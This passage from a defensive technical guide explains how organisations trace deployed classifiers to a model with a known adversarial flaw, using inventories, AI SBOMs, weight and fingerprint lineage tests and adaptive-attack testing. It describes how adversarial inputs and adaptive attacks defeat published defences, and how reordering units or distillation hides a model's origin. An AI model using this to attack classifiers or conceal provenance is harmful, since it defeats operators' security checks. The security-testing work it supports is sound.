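| Key performance indicators | 2 | May include results of robustness tests |

The fields for the model's digest, version and lineage matter most here. The lineage field can identify the model that the vendor fine-tuned or distilled, which a search by digest can't reveal. There is no dedicated field for the decision threshold or the number of installations. A company still has to match each SBOM with its own records to find out where the product runs.

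Two vendors that use the same model may record digests that don't match. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's example for the digest field is the hash of the weights, the model file or other files related to the model, so one vendor could record the digest of the weights file and another the digest of a whole package. When the team asks a vendor for a digest, it should also ask which file the digest belongs to.

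The fields are voluntary and, according to the G7 group, create no legal requirements. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked much of the proposal. But he said many of the clusters are "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports. Friedman and Leiserson add that a list with no mandatory part can't serve as a baseline, and fields such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties" are too open-ended.

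Their criticism of the input-output field matters for adversarial inputs because a vendor would use that field to describe how the product shrinks or compresses a picture. Two vendors could fill it in correctly with very different amounts of detail. The digest and version fields are much better defined, so a buyer can reasonably insist on them without waiting for agreement on the rest.

An ordinary SBOM is a weaker source because it may leave out the affected model. In the July 2026 guidance, CISA and its partners say that if a component isn't listed, a recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw in it doesn't affect the product. But they also allow suppliers to leave out files that aren't code, and a supplier could decide that this includes a weights file. Their definition of a dependency covers only components that another component needs to work. A fine-tuned model runs without its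 parent, so a supplier who follows the definition literally wouldn't list the parent. If an ordinary SBOM doesn't mention the affected model, the team should still ask the vendor.

In the example, eight of the 20 products come with an SBOM for AI from the vendor. Three of these SBOMs list the affected model, and five list other models with a documented origin. The vendors of the other 12 products either have no SBOM for AI or won't say which model they use.

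For a hosted service, the company never has the weights file, so it can't compute a digest. CISA and its partners note that these services change so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer. They suggest that customers could retrieve snapshots automatically. More simply, the company can ask each provider which model version it used on each date. In the example, two of the ten providers confirm that they used the affected model and give dates, and the other eight give no useful answer.

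### Inventories that agencies and banks already keep

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires most US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI every year. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The White House budget office, OMB, issues the instructions. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies had to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. Agencies must include AI inside products they buy, as well as planned and recently retired uses.

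These inventories are a starting point for a search but can't replace it, because they count purposes instead of installations. An agency could report 400 cameras that do the same job as a single use. The form has fields for the vendor and the system's name, which are useful search keys, but none for the model's version, its digest or the number of installations.

OMB also lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including cybersecurity, sorting incoming e-mail and unlocking phones by face recognition. All of these can involve classifiers that somebody may want to fool. Agencies must list such a use separately only if they consider it "high-impact".

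A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that a list exists. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021. The totals depend heavily on what agencies think they have to report. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed about 3,600 uses for 2025. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting.

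US banks have no comparable duty under the current guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes a model inventory as "common industry practice" and says that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI but covers other AI models, so it would normally apply to a classifier that detects fraud.

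The Federal Reserve also recommends assessing the combined risk from models that rely on the same data or methods. A bank that follows this advice has a reason to record which models share a backbone, which would help it find related classifiers after an incident. However, the guidance doesn't prescribe an inventory field for this, and a bank's inventory may leave out classifiers with no obvious financial role, such as those in door cameras.

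### Recording who controls the input

An attacker has to get an altered input to the classifier, so the team should record who can supply the input to each instance. It should also record what outsiders can see of the output and what happens after a wrong label. An entry for one camera might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instance | Camera 217, north entrance, software 4.8 |
| Link to the affected model | Same digest |
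| Input processing and threshold | Shrinks frames to 224 by 224 pixels; reports a person at 0.8 or higher |
| Who can supply input | Anyone who walks past |
| What outsiders can see | Whether an alarm sounds, but no scores |
| Effect of a missed person | Nobody is alerted to an intruder at night |
| Evidence | The camera reported the digest on 2 December |
| Status | Affected |

The team should trace each instance's input back to its origin. Any customer can send an altered picture to a server that sorts website uploads, even if the server is inside the company's network. A camera in a locked storeroom is less exposed than the same camera at the entrance, although a dishonest employee could still reach it. Recording these differences lets the team begin with the instances that strangers can reach and whose errors would do the most harm.

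Outsiders may also have the weights. If the company sells the same camera to the public, an attacker can buy one, extract the weights file and prepare an attack in private. The company should then record, in the entry for every camera with that file, that attackers may have full access to the model.

### Keeping a list of unknowns

After all these searches, the team has linked 600 of the 640 instances to the affected model.

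| Search | Instances added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the original file | 400 | 400 |
| Digest of the quantised file | 150 | 550 |
| Parent field in the model registry | 45 | 595 |
| Vendors' SBOMs for AI | 3 | 598 |
| Answers from hosted-service providers | 2 | 600 |

Five of the remaining 40 are bought products whose documented model has a different origin. The team shouldn't mark them "not affected" for that reason alone, because adversarial inputs can also transfer between unrelated models. The team can test them after the instances with a known link to the affected model.

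The other 35 are unknown: 15 servers, 12 bought products and eight hosted services. They make up 5.5% of the fleet but could carry a larger share of the risk, because one hosted service that checks identity documents could matter more than a hundred storeroom cameras.

Each unknown needs its own entry with the missing fact, the person who may know it, and a date for the next attempt to find out. Friedman and Leiserson also want organisations to record such gaps. CISA and its partners ask suppliers to say whether they don't know a fact or are withholding it, and the team should record the same distinction. If a vendor is withholding the model's name, the company can press for an answer or require disclosure in the next contract. If the vendor doesn't know either, the team will have to examine the classifier for signs of where it came from.

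## How can an undocumented system be traced to the affected model?

An organisation with no record of where a classifier came from can still look for evidence in the classifier's weights or outputs. In the invented fleet of 640 instances, 35 have no known origin: 15 servers, 12 bought products and eight hosted services. The team can read the weights on its own servers. For most of the other 20, it can only send inputs and look at the labels returned, which gives weaker evidence.

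### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, whereas training from scratch starts from random ones. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with a million weights, and the change is a tenth as long as the parent's weight vector. If the change points in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. Even if the change is as long as the parent's vector, the cosine is still about 0.71. Two unrelated random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

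Unrelated models of the same design can have somewhat similar weights, for example because many networks contain scaling factors that start at 1 and stay close to it. The tester therefore needs to know how much similarity to expect by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, work this out from the order of a network's hidden units, the numbers it computes in its inner layers. This order is arbitrary because moving a unit together with its weights doesn't change the network's output.

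One test shuffles the units of one model many times and compares each shuffled version with the other model. If the two models started from independent random weights, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. The probability that it would match better than all of 999 shuffled versions is then 1 in 1,000.

The tester can thus choose the false-positive rate, which stays the same even if both models learned from the same data. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 language models of one design and detected all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had received further training equal to 37.5% of its parent's original training. The model's owner has to provide only the weights.

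Someone trying to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by reordering the units after fine-tuning. A second test starts by pairing the units that behave most alike, so it also works after reordering and between different designs. Its false-positive rate isn't exact, but the test behaved as expected on 141 independent pairs. It can also show which layers two models share, which would help with classifiers that have only a backbone in common. Zhu and colleagues tried both tests only on language models, although the units of image networks can be reordered in the same way.

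Neither test is meant to detect distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights.

In the example, the 15 servers run only two models, so the team needs two comparisons. Both models turn out to be related to the affected one, which raises the number of linked instances from 600 to 615.

### Estimating the distance between generations

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, developed a test that also indicates how many rounds of fine-tuning separate two models. It begins by calculating the weights of a third network:

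θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P are the parent's weights, θ_C the suspect's, and θ₀ the parent's weights before any training. If a weight started at 0.10 and is now 0.50 in the parent and 0.45 in the suspect, its value in the third network is 0.15.

The tester sends the same pictures to the suspect, the parent and the third network, and records their features. Some pictures are typical of a label, and others lie near the boundary between two of the parent's labels. A small auxiliary network then combines the features of the suspect and the third network. If the suspect descends from the parent, the combined features should point in nearly the same direction as the parent's. The score is the cosine between the combined features and the parent's.

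Shang and colleagues trained more than 500 ResNet-18 classifiers and a second family of classifiers with another design. For the ResNet-18 classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for parent and child, around 0.54–0.57 for grandparent and grandchild, and below 0.20 for unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.3, the test found 98–100% of the true links and wrongly linked 0–3% of unrelated pairs. These figures include cases where an attacker deleted 10% of the weights before fine-tuning.

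The owner has to provide much more for this test: the parent's weights from before and after training, and pictures based on its training data. A vendor may well not have kept the initial weights. The tester also needs known parent–child pairs to train the auxiliary network.

Distillation weakens the test considerably. When the distilled copy was 65% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, the test found 76% of the links. It missed nearly a quarter of them, although Shang and colleagues call the result almost perfect. When the copy was 49% accurate, the test found only 36%. Heavy pruning also hides descent, but deleting more than half of the weights made the classifiers much less accurate, so few people would want to use them.

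### Rebuilding a family tree

Ogawa and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the family tree of a set of undocumented models without reading their weights. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to a known answer. Fine-tuning raises this probability for the training examples, and the model's descendants partly keep the increase.

For each possible parent f of a model m, the method measures how much the average log-probability rises from f to m on each fine-tuning task. It then calculates

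s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

where δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the two largest changes and δ_min is the smallest. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only. Changes of 0.80, 0.05 and −0.02 give a score of 0.75. A grandparent differs on two tasks, so changes of 0.80, 0.60 and 0 give only 0.20. If f is really a descendant of m, the largest difference is negative, and so is the score. The method then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

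Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine language models. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they used the actual training examples, and 56% of the time when they used other examples of the same tasks. Choosing at random would be correct 13–17% of the time. The method requires a list of all fine-tuning tasks. It can't represent a model merged from two parents, and it assumes that no intermediate generation is missing from the collection.

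Where the weights are available, simple distances between them worked much better. They recovered every link in all 25 trees, but not the direction of the links. The fine-tuning in these trees changed the models only slightly, so heavier changes could be harder to trace. Links without a direction are usually enough to decide which systems to test, unless the flaw arose during fine-tuning.

### Agreement compared with unrelated models

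If the suspect system can only be queried, the simplest test is to send the same inputs to it and to the affected model and count how often their outputs agree. To decide how much agreement is suspicious, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which do similar work but which the suspect was not derived from. They conclude that the suspect is derived from the affected model only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

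Suppose the suspect agrees with the affected model on 60% of inputs and with the closest control on 50%. With 100 inputs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the test finds no link. With 1,000 inputs, it would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

In trials on more than 600 language models, with 3,000 prompts each, the tester didn't know the parent in advance. The test missed 10–20% of the derived models, and 5–10% of the links it reported were wrong. When Nikolić and colleagues gave the test one suspected parent, as a notice would, almost all of the links it reported were correct.

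The owner only has to give the tester query access to the affected model or its answers to a list of inputs. Finding good controls is harder. When Nikolić and colleagues used four randomly chosen controls, 45% of the reported links were wrong in one collection of models and more than 90% in a more varied one. Controls too different from the affected model make ordinary similarity look like evidence of a link, while a control derived from the affected model can hide a true link.

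This test also needs inputs on which unrelated models often disagree. Two unrelated person detectors that are each right 95% of the time and err independently will agree on 90.5% of ordinary pictures. Nikolić and colleagues cut their prompts from 3,000 to 500 by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most. For a classifier, inputs near the decision boundary are the natural choice.

### Fingerprints from the decision boundary

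A fingerprint is a set of inputs and the labels the affected model gives them. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) makes one from 100 pictures. For each, it starts with a training picture and chooses the classifier's least likely label. It then changes the picture along the gradient until that label's score exceeds the original label's by a small margin k. If k is too small, slight changes to the model alter the label, and if it is too large, unrelated classifiers start to give the same labels.

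They tested the fingerprint on 39 classifiers derived from three originals and on 170 unrelated ones. The table shows the results for photographs with ten possible labels.

| Suspect classifier | Labels that matched the fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or partly retrained on the original data | 100% |
| Up to 40% of weights deleted, then retrained | 100% |
| 7/16 of filters deleted, then retrained | 71% |
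| Same design and training data, different random start | 0–9% |
| Other network designs | 0–3% |
| Random forests | 0% |

On the two larger sets of labels, the gap between derived and unrelated classifiers was even wider. A threshold of 50%, for example, would have produced no false positives or false negatives in any of these tests. The owner needs full access to the affected model to make the fingerprint, but the tester needs only 100 labels from the suspect classifier. Making the fingerprint took between 38 seconds and about two hours. Because the pictures are adversarial inputs for the affected model, a vendor should share them only with operators who need them.

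However, all the derived classifiers in these tests still did the original task. When Shang and colleagues tried IPGuard on classifiers that developers had fine-tuned for other tasks, it found 11–20% of the true links and wrongly flagged 11–20% of unrelated pairs, so it was no better than guessing. Shrinking or compressing pictures inside a product could also push them back across the boundary. A bought product that fails to match may therefore still be derived from the affected model.

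IPGuard also fails on distilled copies. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, therefore look for adversarial inputs that fool such copies but not independently trained classifiers. The owner first trains 18 copies on the original's answers and 18 independent classifiers on the true labels. Each candidate input then gets the score

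share of copies fooled × (1 − share of independent classifiers fooled)

where "fooled" means that the classifier gives the same wrong label as the original. An input that fools 90% of the copies and 40% of the independent classifiers scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Lukas and colleagues keep only inputs that score at least 0.95 on the classifiers they trained.

In a test on ten new classifiers, every copy matched the fingerprint better than any independent classifier did, so a suitable threshold would have separated them without error. But even ten correct results out of ten are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. Copies still matched the fingerprint after fine-tuning and moderate pruning, but adversarially training a copy from scratch reduced the match to 15%. A vendor who does this to make a copy more robust may unintentionally hide its origin.

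### Testing whether a service has changed its model

For a hosted service, the provider may already have named a model, and the question is whether the service really runs it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary even if both models are identical. The test compares this normal variation with the difference between the two sets:

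D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same word or part of a word. If similarity averages 20 within each set and 15 between them, D is 10. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times to see how large D gets by chance.

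In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected conversion to 16-bit weights much less often. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, they found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

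A service whose outputs differ from the affected model's may still have the flaw, because the provider may have quantised that model. The size of the difference doesn't settle this either, since one company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different language model did. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test that measures how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks the words the service chose. It needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but typically 100 from the trusted copy, along with that copy's probabilities.

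The trusted answers can come from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date, so a company can save a set of answers now and repeat the queries every month. Classifiers make this easier because they normally give the same input the same label each time. If a new model would change 1% of the labels, 300 saved inputs have a 95% chance of revealing it. Ten inputs are enough if they lie so close to the boundary that half of the labels would change. A changed label may also come from a new threshold or new input processing, so the company still has to ask the provider what changed.

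### Why unrelated models can match

Two classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, even if neither derives from the other. Both learn which labels are easily confused, such as "cat" and "dog", and may also rely on the same fragile features. Lukas and colleagues found that independent classifiers gave the fingerprint's wrong label more than half the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten labels. They suggest that similar classes and shared training data both contribute.

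Unrelated classifiers probably matched so rarely in IPGuard's tests largely because IPGuard chooses the least likely label. If one classifier labels an altered cat "dog", another may well do the same, but few would independently label it "truck". This protection disappears with only two labels, because any error then counts as a match.

The best safeguard is to include controls trained on the same data as the affected model, if the team can find or train them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) instead uses about 2,500 pairs of untrained networks as a baseline for comparing two models' outputs on random inputs. Random inputs avoid the subject matter of the training data, but untrained networks can't show how much similarity comes from learning the same task.

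A large search can also produce more false matches than true ones. If 10 of 1,000 systems descend from the affected model, a test that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about 10 true matches and 20 false ones. Before replacing a product because of a match, the team should ask the vendor to confirm the model's origin or allow a comparison of weights. Until then, the team should record the test result in the inventory, such as "matched 83 of 100 fingerprint inputs; the closest control matched 12", with the status "under investigation". A false match can still be useful, because a classifier that shares the affected model's mistakes may also share its weakness.

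### Why not just attack the system?

For a system that strangers can reach, it often makes sense for the team to try an attack before tracing the system's origin. Anyone who can query the system can also attack it. If an attack succeeds, the system is vulnerable whatever its origin, and the team can start repairing it at once.

But an attack shows only whether that method works on that system today. If somebody discovers next year that the affected model's backbone contains a backdoor, today's attacks will probably have missed it, because they don't include the secret pattern that triggers it. An organisation can then look up which of its systems use the backbone if it has already traced them, but if it has only attacked them, it has to start again.

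Tracing also helps interpret a failed attack. In the 2018 experiments on classifiers built from public models, standard attacks on the public model almost never fooled the derived classifier, but attacks on the public model's features often did. If the standard attack fails on a bought product and tracing then suggests that the product uses a known backbone, the team should try again with an attack on that backbone's features.

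## How is each deployed instance tested, and what does a pass show?

Knowing which model an instance runs helps a team choose an attack, but the team still has to test whether it works on that instance. One reproducible error proves that an instance is vulnerable, but a pass can't prove that it isn't, because no team can try every possible input. The value of a pass depends on which attacks the team tried, how often and when.

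### Four steps, in order

The team first tests each instance on unaltered inputs, because a wrong label on an altered picture is evidence of an attack only if the instance labels the original correctly. For example, if a door camera detects the person in 59 of 64 unaltered pictures, the team counts results only for the altered versions of those 59. If the camera does much worse on ordinary pictures than the same model does elsewhere, the team should first look for a dirty lens, a different threshold or the wrong file. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, gives similar advice for AI agents, because without a check under normal conditions, a tester can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

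The second step is a replay test, in which the team sends the instance unchanged copies of known adversarial inputs, such as those from a vendor's notice or an earlier incident. The test is quick and needs no access to the weights. If the inputs make the instance err, it is affected, and the team can start repairing it without waiting for the other steps.

Next, the team sends the same inputs by the route an attacker would use. For a server that checks uploads, the team uses the ordinary upload form so that the inputs go through any compression and filters. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this for chatbot tests, and the same reason applies to classifiers. For a camera, somebody prints the pattern and holds it up at the distances, angles and light levels that occur at the door. The team should also test a plain sticker of the same size. If the camera still misses the person, the error came from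 covering that area and not from the pattern. If a pattern works as a file but not through the lens, the model has a flaw, but the test has not shown a way to get past the door, so the team should record both results.

In the last step, the team attacks the instance under test with new adversarial inputs made specifically against it. This works best with the instance's own weights, and the team usually makes the inputs on a copy with the same weights file, input processing and threshold. For a small device, the copy must use the quantised file. To check the copy, the team compares digests and runs 300 ordinary pictures through both systems. If every label agrees, the team can be 95% confident that the two would disagree on fewer than 1% of such pictures. The team then tries the new inputs on the real instance.

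If a vendor won't provide the weights, the team can attack the classifier with queries or train a substitute model. The team should record that it lacked the weights, because an attacker who extracts them may do better.

### Keeping the test away from live service

A fresh attack can take thousands of queries per picture, which could slow a live server or set off alarms. Running it on a copy avoids both problems. The team can record frames from the live camera and feed them to the copy, or mount a spare camera beside the real one. The team then needs to test the live instance with only the few inputs that worked on the copy. They should run this live test at a quiet time, warn whoever receives the alarms, and have a guard watch the door.

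Wrong labels must not have real consequences during the test. If a classifier approves payments, for example, the team should use a test account from which no money can leave. If the product learns from the inputs it receives, the team also has to keep its altered files out of the training data, because they could poison the model.

The team should handle altered malicious files only on isolated computers and test altered traffic signs only on a closed course. To test a hosted service, the company needs the provider's permission, because the queries look like a real attack.

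### Three verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The instance repeatedly mislabels an altered input and repeatedly labels the original correctly | The input, its route, the size of the change and the success rate |
| Not shown to be affected | The team completed all four steps and found no such input | The attacks, the number of inputs, the limits on the change, the access and the date |
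| Could not be tested | The team couldn't complete one of the steps | The missing step and what would make it possible |

The first verdict requires repeated tests because cameras also make random errors. A camera that misses 2% of people at random will miss at least one person in 59 unaltered pictures about 70% of the time, so one miss among 59 altered pictures is weak evidence that the alteration caused it. If the camera misses the altered picture in all ten trials and detects the original in all ten, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

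A team that has replayed some files but couldn't run a fresh attack should choose the third verdict, "could not be tested", and add the replay result. A manager who sees that verdict will know that testing is unfinished. OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises testers of AI agents to report gaps in coverage as findings.

"Not shown to be affected" is a weaker claim than "not affected", a status vendors use in VEX statements. NTIA, a US agency that helped develop VEX, defines "not affected" to mean that the vulnerability requires no remediation. CISA (2022) cautions that VEX statements concern specific known vulnerabilities, so a vendor can correctly report that one printed pattern doesn't affect its camera even if a different pattern would. When a team must choose a VEX status for an instance that passed, "under investigation" is safer unless the team can also explain why the flaw can't occur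 in that instance.

### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose an affected instance mislabels each altered input with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. Then

P(no success in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the team needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate on an affected instance | Chance that five inputs all fail | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
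|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.008% | 2 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 7.2% | 69% | 41 |

The researchers who found the Cylance bypass reported a success rate of around 85%. The two lower rates are close to the average transfer rates that Mamede and colleagues measured between deepfake detectors. Five inputs are therefore enough to test an exact copy with a strong attack. If a team tries five files from a notice about an unrelated product and none of them causes an error, the team has learned very little.

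The team can also turn the calculation round. If n independent trials produce no success, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 59 attack attempts succeeds, the attack's success rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence. If none of 299 succeeds, the rate is below 1% with the same confidence. These bounds apply only to inputs made by the same method, with the same limit on the change and from the same kind of picture. For example, a test in which 59 small stickers fail doesn't show whether larger ones would fail too.

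Whether a rate of 1% is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. Someone who can upload 300 different altered pictures would get at least one past such a classifier 95% of the time, while someone at a guarded door may have only one attempt.

### When trials are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly the same picture, so 59 frames give much less information than 59 separate photographs. If the team makes several altered versions of each original, it can estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

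n_eff ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions per original and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose the team makes ten versions of each of six pictures, 60 in all, and ρ is 0.5. The test is then worth about 60 / 5.5 ≈ 11 independent trials. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 24%, compared with 5% for 60 independent trials. The team can't measure ρ when every trial fails, so it does better to start with 60 different pictures.

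Sending the same file again to a classifier that always gives it the same label adds no evidence. Repeating a test is useful when the input comes from a camera, because light and position vary, or when the classifier uses random numbers.

All the trials can also fail for the same reason. If a phone app's compression removes the perturbation from each of the 299 test pictures, every attack fails. That result is correct for those files, but an attacker who includes the compression when computing the perturbation might still succeed every time.

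### Checking 400 cameras that should be identical

A company doesn't need to run a fresh attack on each of 400 cameras that share a weights file, input processing and threshold. One thorough test is enough if the cameras really are the same. To check this, the company can inspect a random sample. If D of N cameras deviate from the expected configuration, the chance that a sample of n includes none of them is

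P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 400 cameras, 20 deviating ones and a sample of 55, this chance is 4.8%. Checking 55 cameras therefore gives 95% assurance of catching a deviation that is present in 20 or more.

Rarer deviations are much harder to catch. The same sample would include at least one of five deviating cameras 52% of the time, and a single deviating camera only 14% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a single one, the company would have to check 380 of the 400. The sample must also be random, because the 55 cameras nearest the office may all have come from one delivery and the deviating ones from another.

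If the cameras can report their digests over the network, checking all 400 is better than sampling, because it takes little more work and finds even one wrong file. The company can do the same for the settings file that contains the threshold. Sampling is still useful for things that somebody has to inspect on site, such as the lens, the lighting and the camera's angle. A sensible plan is to compare every digest remotely and then test 55 randomly chosen cameras with printed patterns.

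### Why a failed replay is weak evidence

A replay test uses inputs made for a different model or an earlier version, and a slight shift in the decision boundary may be enough to stop them from causing errors. For example, the deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues seldom erred on inputs made for another detector, although direct attacks on them nearly always succeeded. A vendor may also have blocked the exact files listed in a notice or trained the model on them. The product would then pass the replay test even if slightly different files still got through.

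Researchers have made the same mistake when testing defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle that has lasted over a decade, in which researchers propose a defence, test it against existing attacks, and see it fail when somebody designs an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective.

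Evaluators therefore use adaptive attacks. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack is built after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Only the stated limits, such as the largest permitted change to the input, restrict the attacker. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluator has to adapt the attack again, so an earlier pass is no longer valid after an update to the model or its input processing.

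The same work recommends counting an input as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Reporting only the best attack's success rate can understate the risk, because different attacks may succeed on different pictures.

An attack described as adaptive may still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the developers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence but had not adapted it to the new one.

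The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues first looked for the one or two parts each defence depended on. They included the input processing in the attack wherever possible and chose an objective that rises only when the input gets closer to a wrong label. If gradients were hard to use, they tried attacks that need only scores or labels.

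"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That was a fair judgment in 2020, but the benchmark by Carlini and colleagues has since shown that AI agents can break some published defences. An operator can now let an agent try first. If the agent fails, a specialist should still try before the team relies on the result.

### A defence that passed the standard test

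A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" attracted attention in 2024 because it seemed robust without adversarial training. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise, and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and attacked it on two collections of small photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The lower rows of the table add one improvement at a time.

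| Attack | Accuracy with 10 possible labels | Accuracy with 100 possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Inputs made on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a better objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each figure is an average of ten runs on only 100 pictures, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

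AutoAttack did badly because the noise changed the gradient from one run to the next and CrossMax made the gradient misleading. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial inputs on that simpler version, and then used them against the complete defence. All their techniques were already known. If a product resists attack, a team can do the same by replacing the step that seems to block the gradient, attacking the simpler version, and trying the resulting inputs on the real instance.

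The developers had also argued that perturbations for a label such as "cat" looked like cats, as they often do with robust models. The attack results show that a model can have this property and still be easy to fool.

A standard test can also measure the wrong outcome. One recent defence adds a dummy label for every real one and trains the network to label an altered cat "dummy cat". The system then reports "cat" for both labels. AutoAttack tries to push any other label above "cat", and "dummy cat" is the easiest to reach, but reaching it doesn't change the final answer. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lowered the scores of both labels together. Accuracy under attack fell to 29.52%, from 58.61% with AutoAttack. A chart in the same paper shows a similar drop, from 56.80% to 26.42%. A team testing a product should therefore define a successful attack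 by what the product finally does, such as opening the door or letting the file through.

### Testing the attack itself

If a fresh attack finds nothing, the attack may be faulty. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial inputs and checking whether the attack can find them. The evaluator retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every test picture is guaranteed to have a nearby adversarial version. If the attack misses some of these, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. This check would have exposed eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the original tests of "ensemble everything everywhere", the attack passed only 60% of the time.

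An operator can run a simpler version of this check by putting the original affected model behind the same input processing as the instance under test and running the same attack. If the attack also fails on the original model, its failure on the instance provides no evidence about the instance's weights.

The team should also vary the size of the permitted change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a failed attack can look like robustness if the test uses only one size. As the permitted change grows, accuracy should eventually fall to almost zero, because a large enough change replaces the whole picture. If accuracy stays at 60% however large the change, the attack is broken.

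Errors in the opposite direction make a sound defence look weak. The first version of the evaluation by Zhang's group had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. One of the defence's developers found it, and the table shows the corrected results. The group now saves the altered pictures to disk and uses a separate program to check them against the original defence. An operator should also save each altered file and have a separate program measure the change before sending the file to the instance.

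Such precautions are not a complete procedure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a checklist of common flaws but describes its items as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns that following them without thought will probably do harm.

### What a certified bound adds

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the label of a particular input. One example is the calculation that each pixel could safely change by up to 0.008 for the linear classifier with 10,000 features. Such exact calculations take too long for large networks.

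Randomised smoothing gets round the problem by changing how the system classifies. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

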